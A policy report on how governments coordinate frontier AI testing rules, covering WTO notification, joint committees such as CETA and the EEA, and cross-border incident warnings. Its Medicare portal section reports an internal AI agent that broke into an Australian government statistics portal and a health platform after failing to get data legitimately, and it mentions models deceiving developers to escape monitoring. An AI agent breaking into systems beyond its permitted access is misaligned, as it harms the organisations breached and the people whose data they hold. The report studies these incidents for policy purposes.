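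Either side could have asked for talks between regulators about a planned act likely to affect transatlantic trade. The other side would have had to take part, but the regulators wouldn't have had to agree on a common rule. Each government would also have considered the other's approach when assessing the likely effects of its own options. The EU's revised proposal of March 2016 put more emphasis on each side's right to regulate and on maintaining levels of protection.

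The Commission already published its plans in its annual work programme, and the US government published its own in the Unified Agenda. The lists would therefore have added less than the duty to discuss them. The 2015 proposal also included a standing body to oversee this cooperation, and members of several parliaments worried about the body's influence.

### Does a testing rule count as a technical regulation?

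The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a technical regulation as a compulsory rule that lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". This excludes the voluntary arrangements in the United States and Britain. The EU directive also treats some voluntary agreements signed by a public authority as technical regulations, so a member state that made a testing agreement with developers might have to notify it.

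Compulsory rules are harder to classify. WTO judges ask whether a measure applies to an identifiable product, sets characteristics for it and is mandatory. Soprana (2024) argues in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* that the EU AI Act meets all three conditions because it applies to products that use AI and sets requirements according to their risk. But in a dispute over seal products, the judges held that rules on how a product is made need a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics. Many duties on AI developers concern the company's procedures and may have only a weak connection to the product.

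China's content test looks most like a technical regulation, because it sets a pass mark for a model's answers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an evaluation but sets no pass mark. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, so it regulates the company more than the model. The agreement has a separate category for testing procedures, but it covers procedures that check whether a product meets a requirement. If a law demands a test but lets the developer decide what result is good enough, it's unclear what requirement the test is checking.

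The agreement also excludes services, so it may not cover every model. A model installed in a robot arrives as part of a product, but a chatbot that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's services agreement, GATS, requires governments to report at least once a year any new laws that significantly affect trade in the services they have opened to foreign suppliers, but they can wait until the law exists. The EU directive avoids this gap because it covers rules aimed specifically at online services and lists "testing and test methods" among the product requirements that states must notify.

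Governments have occasionally used these doubts to deflect complaints at the WTO. South Korea argued that its standard for a mobile internet platform belonged under the services agreement, and China said it had notified a data rule only out of goodwill. Lachmann finds few such objections and no recent ones about digital products. When China questioned the AI Act, the EU answered the substance of its questions. That practice is helpful, but a government that didn't want to notify a testing rule would still have respectable legal arguments.

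Under Article 3.2, a member government must also notify the WTO of technical regulations made one level below its central government, unless they are substantially the same as a national rule it has already reported. If California's SB 53 counts as a technical regulation, the US federal government was responsible for notifying the WTO of it, even though the current administration wants to override state AI laws.

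### What security allows a government to keep back

Calling a rule a security measure doesn't exempt it from the WTO procedure. India tried this with its rules on telecommunications equipment. According to Lachmann, the United States replied that the agreement itself lists national security among the legitimate objectives of a technical regulation. A government pursuing that objective still has to avoid restricting trade more than necessary.

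However, Article 10.8.3 lets governments withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. A government could announce that it will test whether models can help people make biological weapons, publish the pass mark and describe the procedure, but keep the questions secret. That would also stop developers from training a model to pass the test. If the government withheld the pass mark too, foreign regulators would know that a rule was coming but could hardly judge whether it was compatible with their own.

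### The AI Act and South Korea's law

Locks (2023) lists AI, drones, automated vehicles and 5G among the digital subjects that governments increasingly notify to the WTO. Lachmann cites a count published in 2024 of around 500 notified measures on digital products, 51 of which had led to trade concerns. Using slightly different criteria, he counts 47 concerns up to mid-2025, more than half of them raised since 2020.

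Those complaints come mostly from a few large economies. The United States took part in raising 25 of Lachmann's 47 complaints, China 21, the EU 18 and Japan 17. China had to answer 19 and the EU 16, but the United States only three. The United States has no compulsory federal rule on frontier testing for other governments to challenge.

The EU AI Act is the clearest test of whether comments make a difference. China initially raised eight points. It wanted the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system and remove officials' access to source code, and later questioned the compliance checks and the fines. The EU replied that its definition built on the OECD's, and that officials would have to give reasons before seeing any code. The final definition remained broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its law to others but took little input from them, and that internal legislative politics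 mattered much more.

Even this notice gave limited warning of the rules for frontier models. The 2021 draft had no compute threshold and no chapter on general-purpose models, which is now the part of the Act that matters most for frontier testing. EU legislators added both during their negotiations, after China had begun commenting. China was worried about the source code of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, whereas the Commission's power under Article 92 concerns general-purpose models.

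South Korea consulted publicly on the decree that sets the compute threshold and other details of its AI Basic Act. It is unclear whether the government also notified the WTO. Before the Korean science ministry released a draft, the US government's International Trade Administration (2025) encouraged companies to send the ministry comments. When the draft came out in September 2025, the American technology trade group CCIA (2025) asked for more precise definitions and objected to the transparency and impact assessment duties.

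The formal comment period ran until 22 December (Asia Business Daily, *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*). Two days later, the ministry named five contested issues, including safety duties, and said it would make only minor amendments (MLex, 2025). It promised to reflect more of the comments in later notices and guidelines. The companies may have gained more from how the ministry applies the law than from changes to its text, but no public record distinguishes their influence from the government's own preference for light regulation.

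### An invented rule, from draft to entry into force

Suppose an EU member state wants to test every frontier model for hacking ability before a company offers it to the public online, and to block the release of any model that breaks into more than a set share of practice networks. The AI Act probably leaves member states little room for such a rule, but the example shows how the WTO and EU procedures apply at the same time.

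- 1 March 2027: The government sends the draft to the Commission and notifies the WTO, allowing 60 days for comments.
- 30 April: The WTO comment period ends. Two countries outside the EU have asked for a higher pass mark, and one wants its own evaluator's results to count.
- 28 May: Another member state delivers a detailed opinion, arguing that the rule will keep its developers out of the market. Without this opinion, the government could have adopted the rule from 1 June.
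- 16 June: A country outside the EU raises a specific trade concern at the WTO. This has no effect on the timetable.
- 1 July: The EU standstill ends, after four months in total, because the rule concerns an online service. For a product, it would have lasted until 1 September.
- 5 July: The government adopts and publishes the rule, with a clearer definition of a practice network and the original pass mark.
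- 5 January 2028: The rule takes effect, after the usual six months.

The whole process takes about ten months, including six for companies to adapt, which a government might allow anyway. If the government had made the pass mark stricter on 14 June, it would have had to notify the Commission again and wait until at least 14 September. If a model had attacked a real hospital in April, the government could probably have adopted the rule at once under both urgency exceptions.

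A country outside the EU would have to follow only the WTO procedure. It could stop taking comments on 30 April, consider them and adopt the rule in May.

### Does early notice delay or weaken rules?

Opponents also learn from early notice when to start lobbying. Companies can ask their own government to complain, and a small country may hesitate to upset a large trading partner. Third World Network reports that in 2026 China used WTO meetings to press the EU to delete or substantially revise parts of a draft cybersecurity law that would let the EU designate certain countries and suppliers as risks. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports the same complaint from an unnamed source. A government planning to exclude a rival country's models on security grounds could expect similar pressure.

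Complaints at the WTO rarely seem to stop a rule that a large power strongly wants. Between 2017 and late November 2025, governments raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, and Lachmann finds no sign that China was willing to adapt either one. But China abandoned another cybersecurity measure that had drawn complaints. When the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods asked members to report on the concerns they had raised, they described close to half as partly or fully resolved. It's hard to tell how many of these resolutions weakened a useful rule and how many removed a pointless obstacle.

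Ireland's health warnings on alcohol are a more troubling case for smaller countries. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists three governments that complained about the labels, led by the United States, and nine that supported them. Ireland had already signed the rule in May 2023, so the complaints didn't prevent its adoption. In July 2025 the government postponed the labels from 2026 to 2028, citing the uncertain trading climate. The threat of American tariffs is a likelier cause than the complaints, and Washington could have made that threat without advance notice of the rule. Still, the WTO committee did allow a dozen governments to oppose one small country together.

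The EU standstill delays a rule by at least three months. The WTO comment period usually lasts two months and can run alongside a parliament's own debate. Negotiations on the AI Act continued for more than two years after its notice, and there is no sign that China's comments prolonged them. The delay would be more of a problem for rules that need frequent revision. If compute thresholds need changing every couple of months, as Heim and Koessler think they may, a 60-day comment period would take up all the time between revisions.

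A government could reduce that problem by notifying other governments of its method for setting the threshold and then updating the number without a new notice, although a large change might still need one. It could also publish every foreign comment, so that its own voters can see who asked for what. Neither step would reveal rules that officials softened before notifying them, or never proposed, because they expected a complaint. If early notice does weaken testing rules, much of the damage would occur this way, and counts of notices and complaints can't detect it.

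## What can a joint committee decide?

Draft-rule notices and comments leave each government to decide alone. A joint committee is a standing body of officials or ministers from two or more governments that supervises an agreement, and some agreements let it take decisions for all of them. Four such bodies show how much these powers vary:

- The joint committee of CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, can bind both sides.
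- The joint committee of the European Economic Area (EEA) extends EU market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but sometimes a national parliament has to approve its decisions.
- The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a political forum with working groups and no power to bind anyone.
- The Financial Stability Board (FSB) writes standards for banks and other financial firms, and relies on its members to review one another.

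| | CETA committee | EEA committee | TTC | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Canada's trade minister, the EU trade commissioner and officials | Representatives of the EU and the three countries | US cabinet members and European Commission vice-presidents | Central banks, finance ministries and regulators, plus international bodies |
| Who sets the agenda | Both sides, through their contact points | Mostly the EU, by passing new laws | The co-chairs | The chair and members, often at the G20's request |
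| How it decides | Mutual consent | Agreement between the EU and the three countries together | Consensus | Consensus |
| Does it bind? | Yes, after any internal procedures | Yes, once in force | No | No |
| Route into domestic law | Each side's own procedures | National law, with parliament's consent where needed | Only if a government acts | Only if members write it into their rules |
| What the public sees | Agenda, summary of minutes, decisions | Decisions, annual report | Joint statements | Standards, peer reviews |

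### CETA and the missing court

Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* lets the committee make decisions only where the agreement provides for them, and only by mutual consent. Its decisions bind both sides, "subject to the completion of any necessary internal requirements and procedures".

The committee's procedures allow it to move quickly. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Rules of procedure of the CETA Joint Committee* (2018), either side can request an agenda item 21 days before a meeting, and members receive the papers 15 days before. Between meetings, the co-chairs can circulate a text with a deadline for objections and adopt it in writing. The committee is supposed to meet every year, but thirty months passed between its first meeting in September 2018 and its second in March 2021.

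It is less clear when a legislature has to approve a decision. The committee can amend CETA's annexes and protocols, which contain much of the practical detail. In a 2016 study for Greenpeace, the Ecologic Institute found it unclear whether these amendments always need domestic approval, because the treaty says only that the parties "may" approve them under their own procedures. *Delegation to Treaty Bodies in EU Agreements* argues that the committees' decisions mostly become binding without the constitutional steps usually needed to take on an international obligation. Courts in Germany and Ireland have since ruled on these powers. Governments that put a test format in such an annex would need to settle beforehand whether changes to it require domestic approval.

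The committee has changed how CETA's protections for foreign investors should be read. According to RegFollower, it adopted an interpretation of terms such as "fair and equitable treatment" that confirms governments' right to regulate for climate, energy and health. Germany's governing parties had asked for a clarification in June 2022. The committee adopted the interpretation in May 2025 or later, since Maninder Sidhu, who became Canada's trade minister that month, took part. Under an earlier decision, published by Global Affairs Canada, the joint committee can adopt an interpretation only after both sides complete their internal procedures and a specialised committee then recommends it.

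But the committee has not managed to open the court that would apply this interpretation. On 29 January 2021, the CETA Joint Committee (2021) adopted Decision No 1/2021 on how an Appellate Tribunal for investment disputes would work. The decision, as published by Global Affairs Canada, even includes a monthly retainer for the tribunal's members. But the investment court can't start work until every EU member state has ratified CETA, which the committee can't do on their behalf. Several states, including France and Italy, still hadn't ratified it at the start of 2025.

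### The European Economic Area and Article 103

The EEA committee mostly copies rules the EU has already made. The steps are described in a fact sheet from EFTA (2007), the association that links the three countries with Switzerland. When the EU adopts a law, EFTA's secretariat asks experts in the three capitals whether it belongs in the EEA, whether it needs adapting and whether any country's constitution requires further approval. The secretariat drafts a decision, a subcommittee clears it, and the committee adopts it. The *Agreement on the European Economic Area* requires the three countries to speak "with one voice", so if Iceland refuses, Norway can't go ahead without it.

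The three countries have more influence earlier, because the Commission must seek their experts' advice while drafting. For example, the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* mentions joint comments on a proposed EU Delivery Act. Once a draft reaches the EU's Council and Parliament, the three countries have little or no formal opportunity to change it.

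The committee has no legislative power, so Article 103 sets out what happens when a decision needs approval from a parliament or in a referendum. The country concerned has six months to report that the approval is complete. If it does not, the decision is applied provisionally, unless the country says that it cannot be. In that case, or if the country rejects the decision, the affected part of the agreement can be suspended a month later, until the parties find a solution. According to a progress report by the EEA Joint Committee (2026), 26 decisions had passed six months without all the necessary approvals in April 2026, up from 19 in October.

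The committee recently extended the EU's carbon border charge, which adds a carbon cost to imports such as steel and cement, to Iceland and Norway. The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* reports that the charge will apply there from 1 January 2027, under a decision that took effect on 18 November 2026. Importers' authorisations will be valid across the enlarged area, according to SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027*, though Liechtenstein stays outside it.

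The committee has not yet done the same for the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024. In a December 2024 note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian ministry promised to prioritize rapid implementation. But Norway would have to change its laws, so the committee's decision would need parliament's consent under Article 103. The Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, and the ministry thought the committee would have to adapt the text before that power could extend to Norway.

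When more of the Act took effect in the EU on 2 August 2026, Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported that Norway and the EEA were still far behind. A ministry note of 12 November in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) confirmed that the Act was still outside the EEA Agreement. The Norwegian government missed its late-summer target and now hopes to present a bill in spring 2027, according to the law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act*. The Act already covers Norwegian firms if people in the EU use their AI systems' output, so the delay affects Norway's own market more than its exports.

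The EEA's joint bodies also couldn't stop the EU from acting alone. In November 2025, the Commission restricted imports of ferro-alloys, including those from its EEA partners, using the agreement's safeguard clause for the first time. Iceland's foreign minister complained to the EEA Council (2026), the ministers' body above the committee, that the EU had suspended "fundamental rights". The Commission replied that it had consulted the three countries throughout and tried to limit the effect on them.

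### The Trade and Technology Council's AI roadmap

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) did not need ratification because it made no binding decisions. It first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021, with ten working groups on subjects such as export controls and technology standards. After each meeting, the co-chairs published a joint statement of what the two sides intended to do.

In December 2022, the TTC published a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks, in which it promised shared terms, cooperation on technical standards and a way to monitor emerging risks. Six months later, experts delivered a list of 65 terms, and a revised edition followed in April 2024. The list gave officials on both sides a common vocabulary for some of their work on testing.

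The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) didn't give the US and EU a common legal threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Six weeks later, EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ for the AI Act. The TTC's roadmap included no commitment to align those numbers, so the mismatch was partly due to the limits of the TTC's mandate. The TTC's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, was its last before the US administration changed in January 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, and no treaty obliged his administration to continue the TTC.

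### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB has no legal power either, but it has lasted much longer. The G20 governments created it in April 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members come from 24 countries and territories and the EU. They commit to applying its standards and undergoing peer review. In a country review, officials from other members examine the country's rules and practice, the members discuss the draft report, and the FSB publishes it with recommendations. The FSB can't fine a country that ignores the recommendations, but the country risks embarrassment and perhaps doubts among investors.

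The FSB changed how the largest banks prepare for failure. In September 2013, G20 leaders asked it to propose how much funding these banks should hold to absorb losses if they collapsed. It published a draft in November 2014 and the final standard a year later. The minimum was 16 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) from January 2019, and rose to 18 per cent in 2022. The standard became binding on banks only when the United States, the EU and others wrote their own versions into law or regulation.

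The FSB couldn't make a government use its preferred method in a crisis. Since 2011, its standards had described how to wind down a failing bank at investors' expense rather than taxpayers'. The Swiss authorities had prepared such a plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank failed in March 2023, they instead arranged a takeover by UBS with state support. In February 2024, eight months after Credit Suisse became part of UBS, the FSB published a peer review of Switzerland that recommended strengthening the supervisor's powers and resources.

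Canada wants to set up a similar board for AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*. Peer review could help national evaluators expose weak tests. But most FSB members have supervisors with legal power over their banks, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation. If reviewers recommended that a country test its models more thoroughly, its evaluator might still be unable to get access to them.

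### What officials could settle for frontier models

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that national evaluators share testing software, definitions of AI incidents, and views on which models to test and for what. They would leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence. But they also hope that evaluators can build shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds", which shows how easily questions of evidence and questions of values get mixed.

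Contact points are the easiest matter for officials to decide. Under CETA, each side had 60 days after the agreement took effect to name one. File formats for test results are nearly as easy, since a bad choice wastes time but rarely changes who can sell a model. A definition of "incident" needs more care, because it may determine what companies have to report.

A capability threshold is political even if experts propose the number, because it determines how much danger the public has to accept and which companies lose money. But a technical choice can change the effect of a threshold without changing the number. Suppose that ministers agree to block any model that has more than a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network during a test. A model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. It passes if the test allows one attempt but fails if the test allows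 ten, because the chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The officials who choose the number of attempts therefore decide whether the company can release the model.

Norway's way of sorting EEA decisions could help a testing committee divide decisions between officials and ministers. The Norwegian Government's *EU-rettsakter som etter en foreløpig oversikt vil kunne behandles i EØS-komiteen* (2026) lists separately the acts that require a new law or money, along with changes to regulations that would significantly limit Norway's freedom of action. Ministers also brief parliament before committee meetings. An information package from Stortinget (2026), Norway's parliament, shows that the acts for the committee's 20 March meeting were on the foreign minister's list for a briefing the day before. A testing committee could apply a similar rule, under which officials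 may change a test unless rerunning the changed version on earlier models would alter which of them passed, in which case the change goes to ministers.

A committee that decides by consensus is poorly suited to stopping a release. The developer's home government can veto the stop if every member has to agree to it, and any government can block a foreign rival's product if every member has to agree to the release. The EU avoids this problem by giving the Commission the power to act alone. According to the Norwegian ministry's November note, the Commission can take interim measures before formally opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious harm, and these can include keeping a model off the market. A joint committee could help other governments respond, but waiting for its agreement would be unwise.

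### Can a committee keep up with new models?

Joint committees can deal with minor technical changes fairly quickly. The EEA Joint Committee took three months to incorporate an EU rule on a form of magnesium in food supplements (Decision No 11/2026) and a little over four months to incorporate an EU decision on British data protection (Decision No 147/2026). But it took more than six years to incorporate a 2019 regulation on business statistics (Decision No 107/2026).

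| Body and subject | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA: magnesium in food supplements | EU rule, November 2025 | Decision, February 2026 | 3 months |
| EEA: British data protection | EU decision, December 2025 | Decision, April 2026 | Over 4 months |
| TTC: 65 AI terms | Roadmap, December 2022 | List, May 2023 | 6 months |
| TTC: AI roadmap | First meeting, September 2021 | Publication, December 2022 | 14 months |
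| FSB: funding to absorb bank losses | G20 request, September 2013 | Standard, November 2015 | 26 months |
| EEA: AI Act | EU adoption, June 2024 | None by 12 November 2026 | 29 months so far |
| CETA: investment interpretation | German request, June 2022 | Adoption, May 2025 or later | About 3 years or more |
| EEA: carbon border charge | EU law, May 2023 | In force, November 2026 | 3½ years |
| EEA: business statistics | EU law, November 2019 | Decision, March 2026 | Over 6 years |

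These cases are not a representative sample, and they had different starting points. The EEA figures may make committees look faster than they are, since the EU had already written the rules. A committee that had to invent a test would probably take longer.

Part of the EEA's problem is the number of acts it has to incorporate. The committee incorporated 388 legal acts between 20 November 2025 and 18 May 2026, a rate of about 790 a year. mitk.am's *Բրյուսելը նախազգուշացնում է ԵՏԳ երկրներին՝ ԵՄ օրենսդրության ներդրման հարցում կուտակված պարտավորությունների պատճառով* (2026) reports that EFTA recorded 807 new acts in 2025, roughly twice as many as a decade earlier, and that the backlog had reached a record 671. In April, the committee counted 595 outstanding acts, 381 of which had applied in the EU for at least six months. Rules on genetically modified food that the EU adopted in 2003 were still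 under discussion.

Informal cooperation can start sooner. On 12 November 2026, the same day as the ministry's note on the AI Act, British and Norwegian ministers met and said they intended to work together on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* proposes that AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, share best practice in testing. They can begin without waiting for a parliament, but the ministers committed only to "explore" this collaboration.

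A testing committee could combine quick technical decisions with slower political ones. Suppose a developer releases a new model every April, August and December. On 1 March, an evaluator finds that current models solve almost every task in a hacking test. The evaluator circulates harder tasks under a written procedure like CETA's, and the other members have until 15 March to object. If nobody does, the new tasks are ready for the April model. A new pass mark would go to ministers instead. If they agreed at once but their parliaments needed six months, it would take effect in September, after the April and August releases.

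Ministers could reduce that delay by choosing a pass mark that doesn't depend on particular tasks. They might, for example, block any model able to carry out an attack that would take a skilled person more than a week. Evaluators could then keep replacing the tasks, provided they could show how long each one takes a skilled person.

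## How are governments warned about a dangerous model or incident?

A danger notice tells a government that a model has shown a dangerous capability or caused an incident. It may lose most of its value within days, whereas draft-rule notices and joint committees work over months. Someone has to notice the event, decide that it is serious enough to report, find the right official and give that official enough detail to act. Several laws now require developers to warn their regulators, but none of the main ones requires a government to warn a foreign government outside the EU.

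### What developers have to report

The EU Code's safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. They run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a developer that reasonably suspects the model caused the harm must report without waiting for proof. California's SB 53 sets a deadline that runs from the discovery of a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act will require faster reporting once it takes effect.

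| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
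| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York state |

Under the Code, the first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The developer can leave gaps if it records them. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

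The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's SB 53 counts theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a model broke into a hospital's network and copied files but hurt nobody, the developer would probably have five days to report it under the Code and no duty to report it in California. New York's amended law follows California's closely, so it probably wouldn't require a report either, despite its shorter deadline.

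*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The Code covers these near misses only when a developer finds a pattern that may be connected to a serious incident.

A dangerous test result alone doesn't trigger any of these deadlines. Developers include it in the reports they must submit around a release or, in California, in their regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If a model became able to break into hospital networks while only the developer's staff were using it, California's government might not be told for weeks.

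### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

In the EU, warnings can come from independent scientists as well as developers. Article 90 of the AI Act lets a panel of these scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

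The Commission informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may then request documents, test the model, order restrictions or do nothing. The panel cannot access a developer's logs itself, though it can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. It is therefore better placed to warn about a weakness in a released model, which outsiders can study, than about something that happened during training.

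In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission evidently didn't think that any reports the two companies had already filed gave it the full picture.

### Can the regulator pass a warning on?

A report under the Code can reach several governments within the EU. Article 78 of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

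SB 53 lets California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. The developer's duty to alert an "authority" within 24 hours is looser, because the statute doesn't require the authority to be American. If a model were about to cause deaths abroad, a developer could arguably comply by calling the police there.

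So the country whose hospital is under attack will hear about it if the developer or another government chooses to share the information.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The times below are Australian.

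| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the cyber intelligence agency, and take the portal offline | 88 |
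| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers get a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | The government tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face disclosed that attack first, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

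Services Australia rated the Medicare breach low-impact, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the delay embarrassed both the company and the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said OpenAI hadn't gone to ministers because its staff saw a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

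Australia had no law requiring a developer to report such an incident. If each foreign rule had applied, its reporting period would have started by 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the incident.

| Rule | Report due | Recipient | Would the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 13 August | An appropriate authority | No, since nobody was in physical danger |
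| RAISE Act | 15 August | New York state | Probably not |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 17 August | AI Office | Probably, if the breach was "serious" |
| SB 53, ordinary deadline | 27 August | California | Probably not |

OpenAI might still have had to report the incident in Europe even though the agent was internal, because Recital 115 of the EU AI Act covers incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. A report filed on the last day the Code allowed would have reached the AI Office in Brussels 24 days before OpenAI's email reached Canberra. The AI Office could then have alerted the Australians, but it wouldn't have had to.

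Even a deadline for reporting directly to Australia would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government then took nine days to inform its senior officials. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia five days after discovering the breach, and the other steps had taken just as long, the prime minister's office would have known after 68 days instead of 92.

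Better monitoring could have saved more time. Kwon said that OpenAI now watches its training runs in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet, and that it had alerted New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours. The last nine days could have been shorter if OpenAI had known of an official on duty to call, instead of emailing a public inbox at 2.42am.

### The US-China incident channel

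The United States and China have gone furthest in announcing a warning channel between governments, but they have made much less progress in building one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

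By 11 November, Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. But he said the governments were still setting up a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

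Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The two countries' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting six days before the summit (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But by early December there was no public sign that the AI incident channel had met or been used to send a warning.

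The channel may also have little information to pass on. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that the White House accord sets no reporting deadline. American officials could therefore share only what companies volunteered, states forwarded or intelligence agencies found out. China has more authority over its companies and requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But it divides the supervision of AI among several agencies, so it isn't clear which one should receive a warning.

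A channel could still be useful before anyone understands an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that an agent in the other's infrastructure wasn't part of a deliberate attack. A good first message would be "Our company's agent may be in your network, and we are shutting it down." But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the warning would need details the recipient could check, such as when the agent entered and which machines it used.

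Hotlines also depend on the relationship they are supposed to protect. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). On 2 and 3 November 2026, defence officials from both countries held a first meeting on new crisis communications, in talks separate from the AI channel.

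### Allies and a common form

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members' cyber agencies routinely exchange threat information and publish joint advisories, so they could share a warning about a dangerous model without a new hotline. But no published rule requires members to warn each other about AI incidents.

In the Medicare case, ASD heard about the breach from Services Australia and then contacted OpenAI. The published timeline shows no earlier warning from an American agency, though the US government may not have known about it.

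Even close allies may have to wait for information about a new model. Politico reported on 24 September, according to Reuters, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The stated aim was to secure American systems first. If the companies complied, Britain would learn about a dangerous capability later than it might have through its own tests.

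The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 items for describing an AI incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. Using it is voluntary, and it sets no deadline or recipient for reports. In draft guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) says that reporting under the AI Act is meant to align with the framework where possible. The guidance doesn't cover the separate reporting duty on developers of frontier models. If both kinds of report used the same items, an official could forward one abroad without rewriting it, which would help with the information sharing that G7 ministers discussed in October (Jiji Press).

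### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

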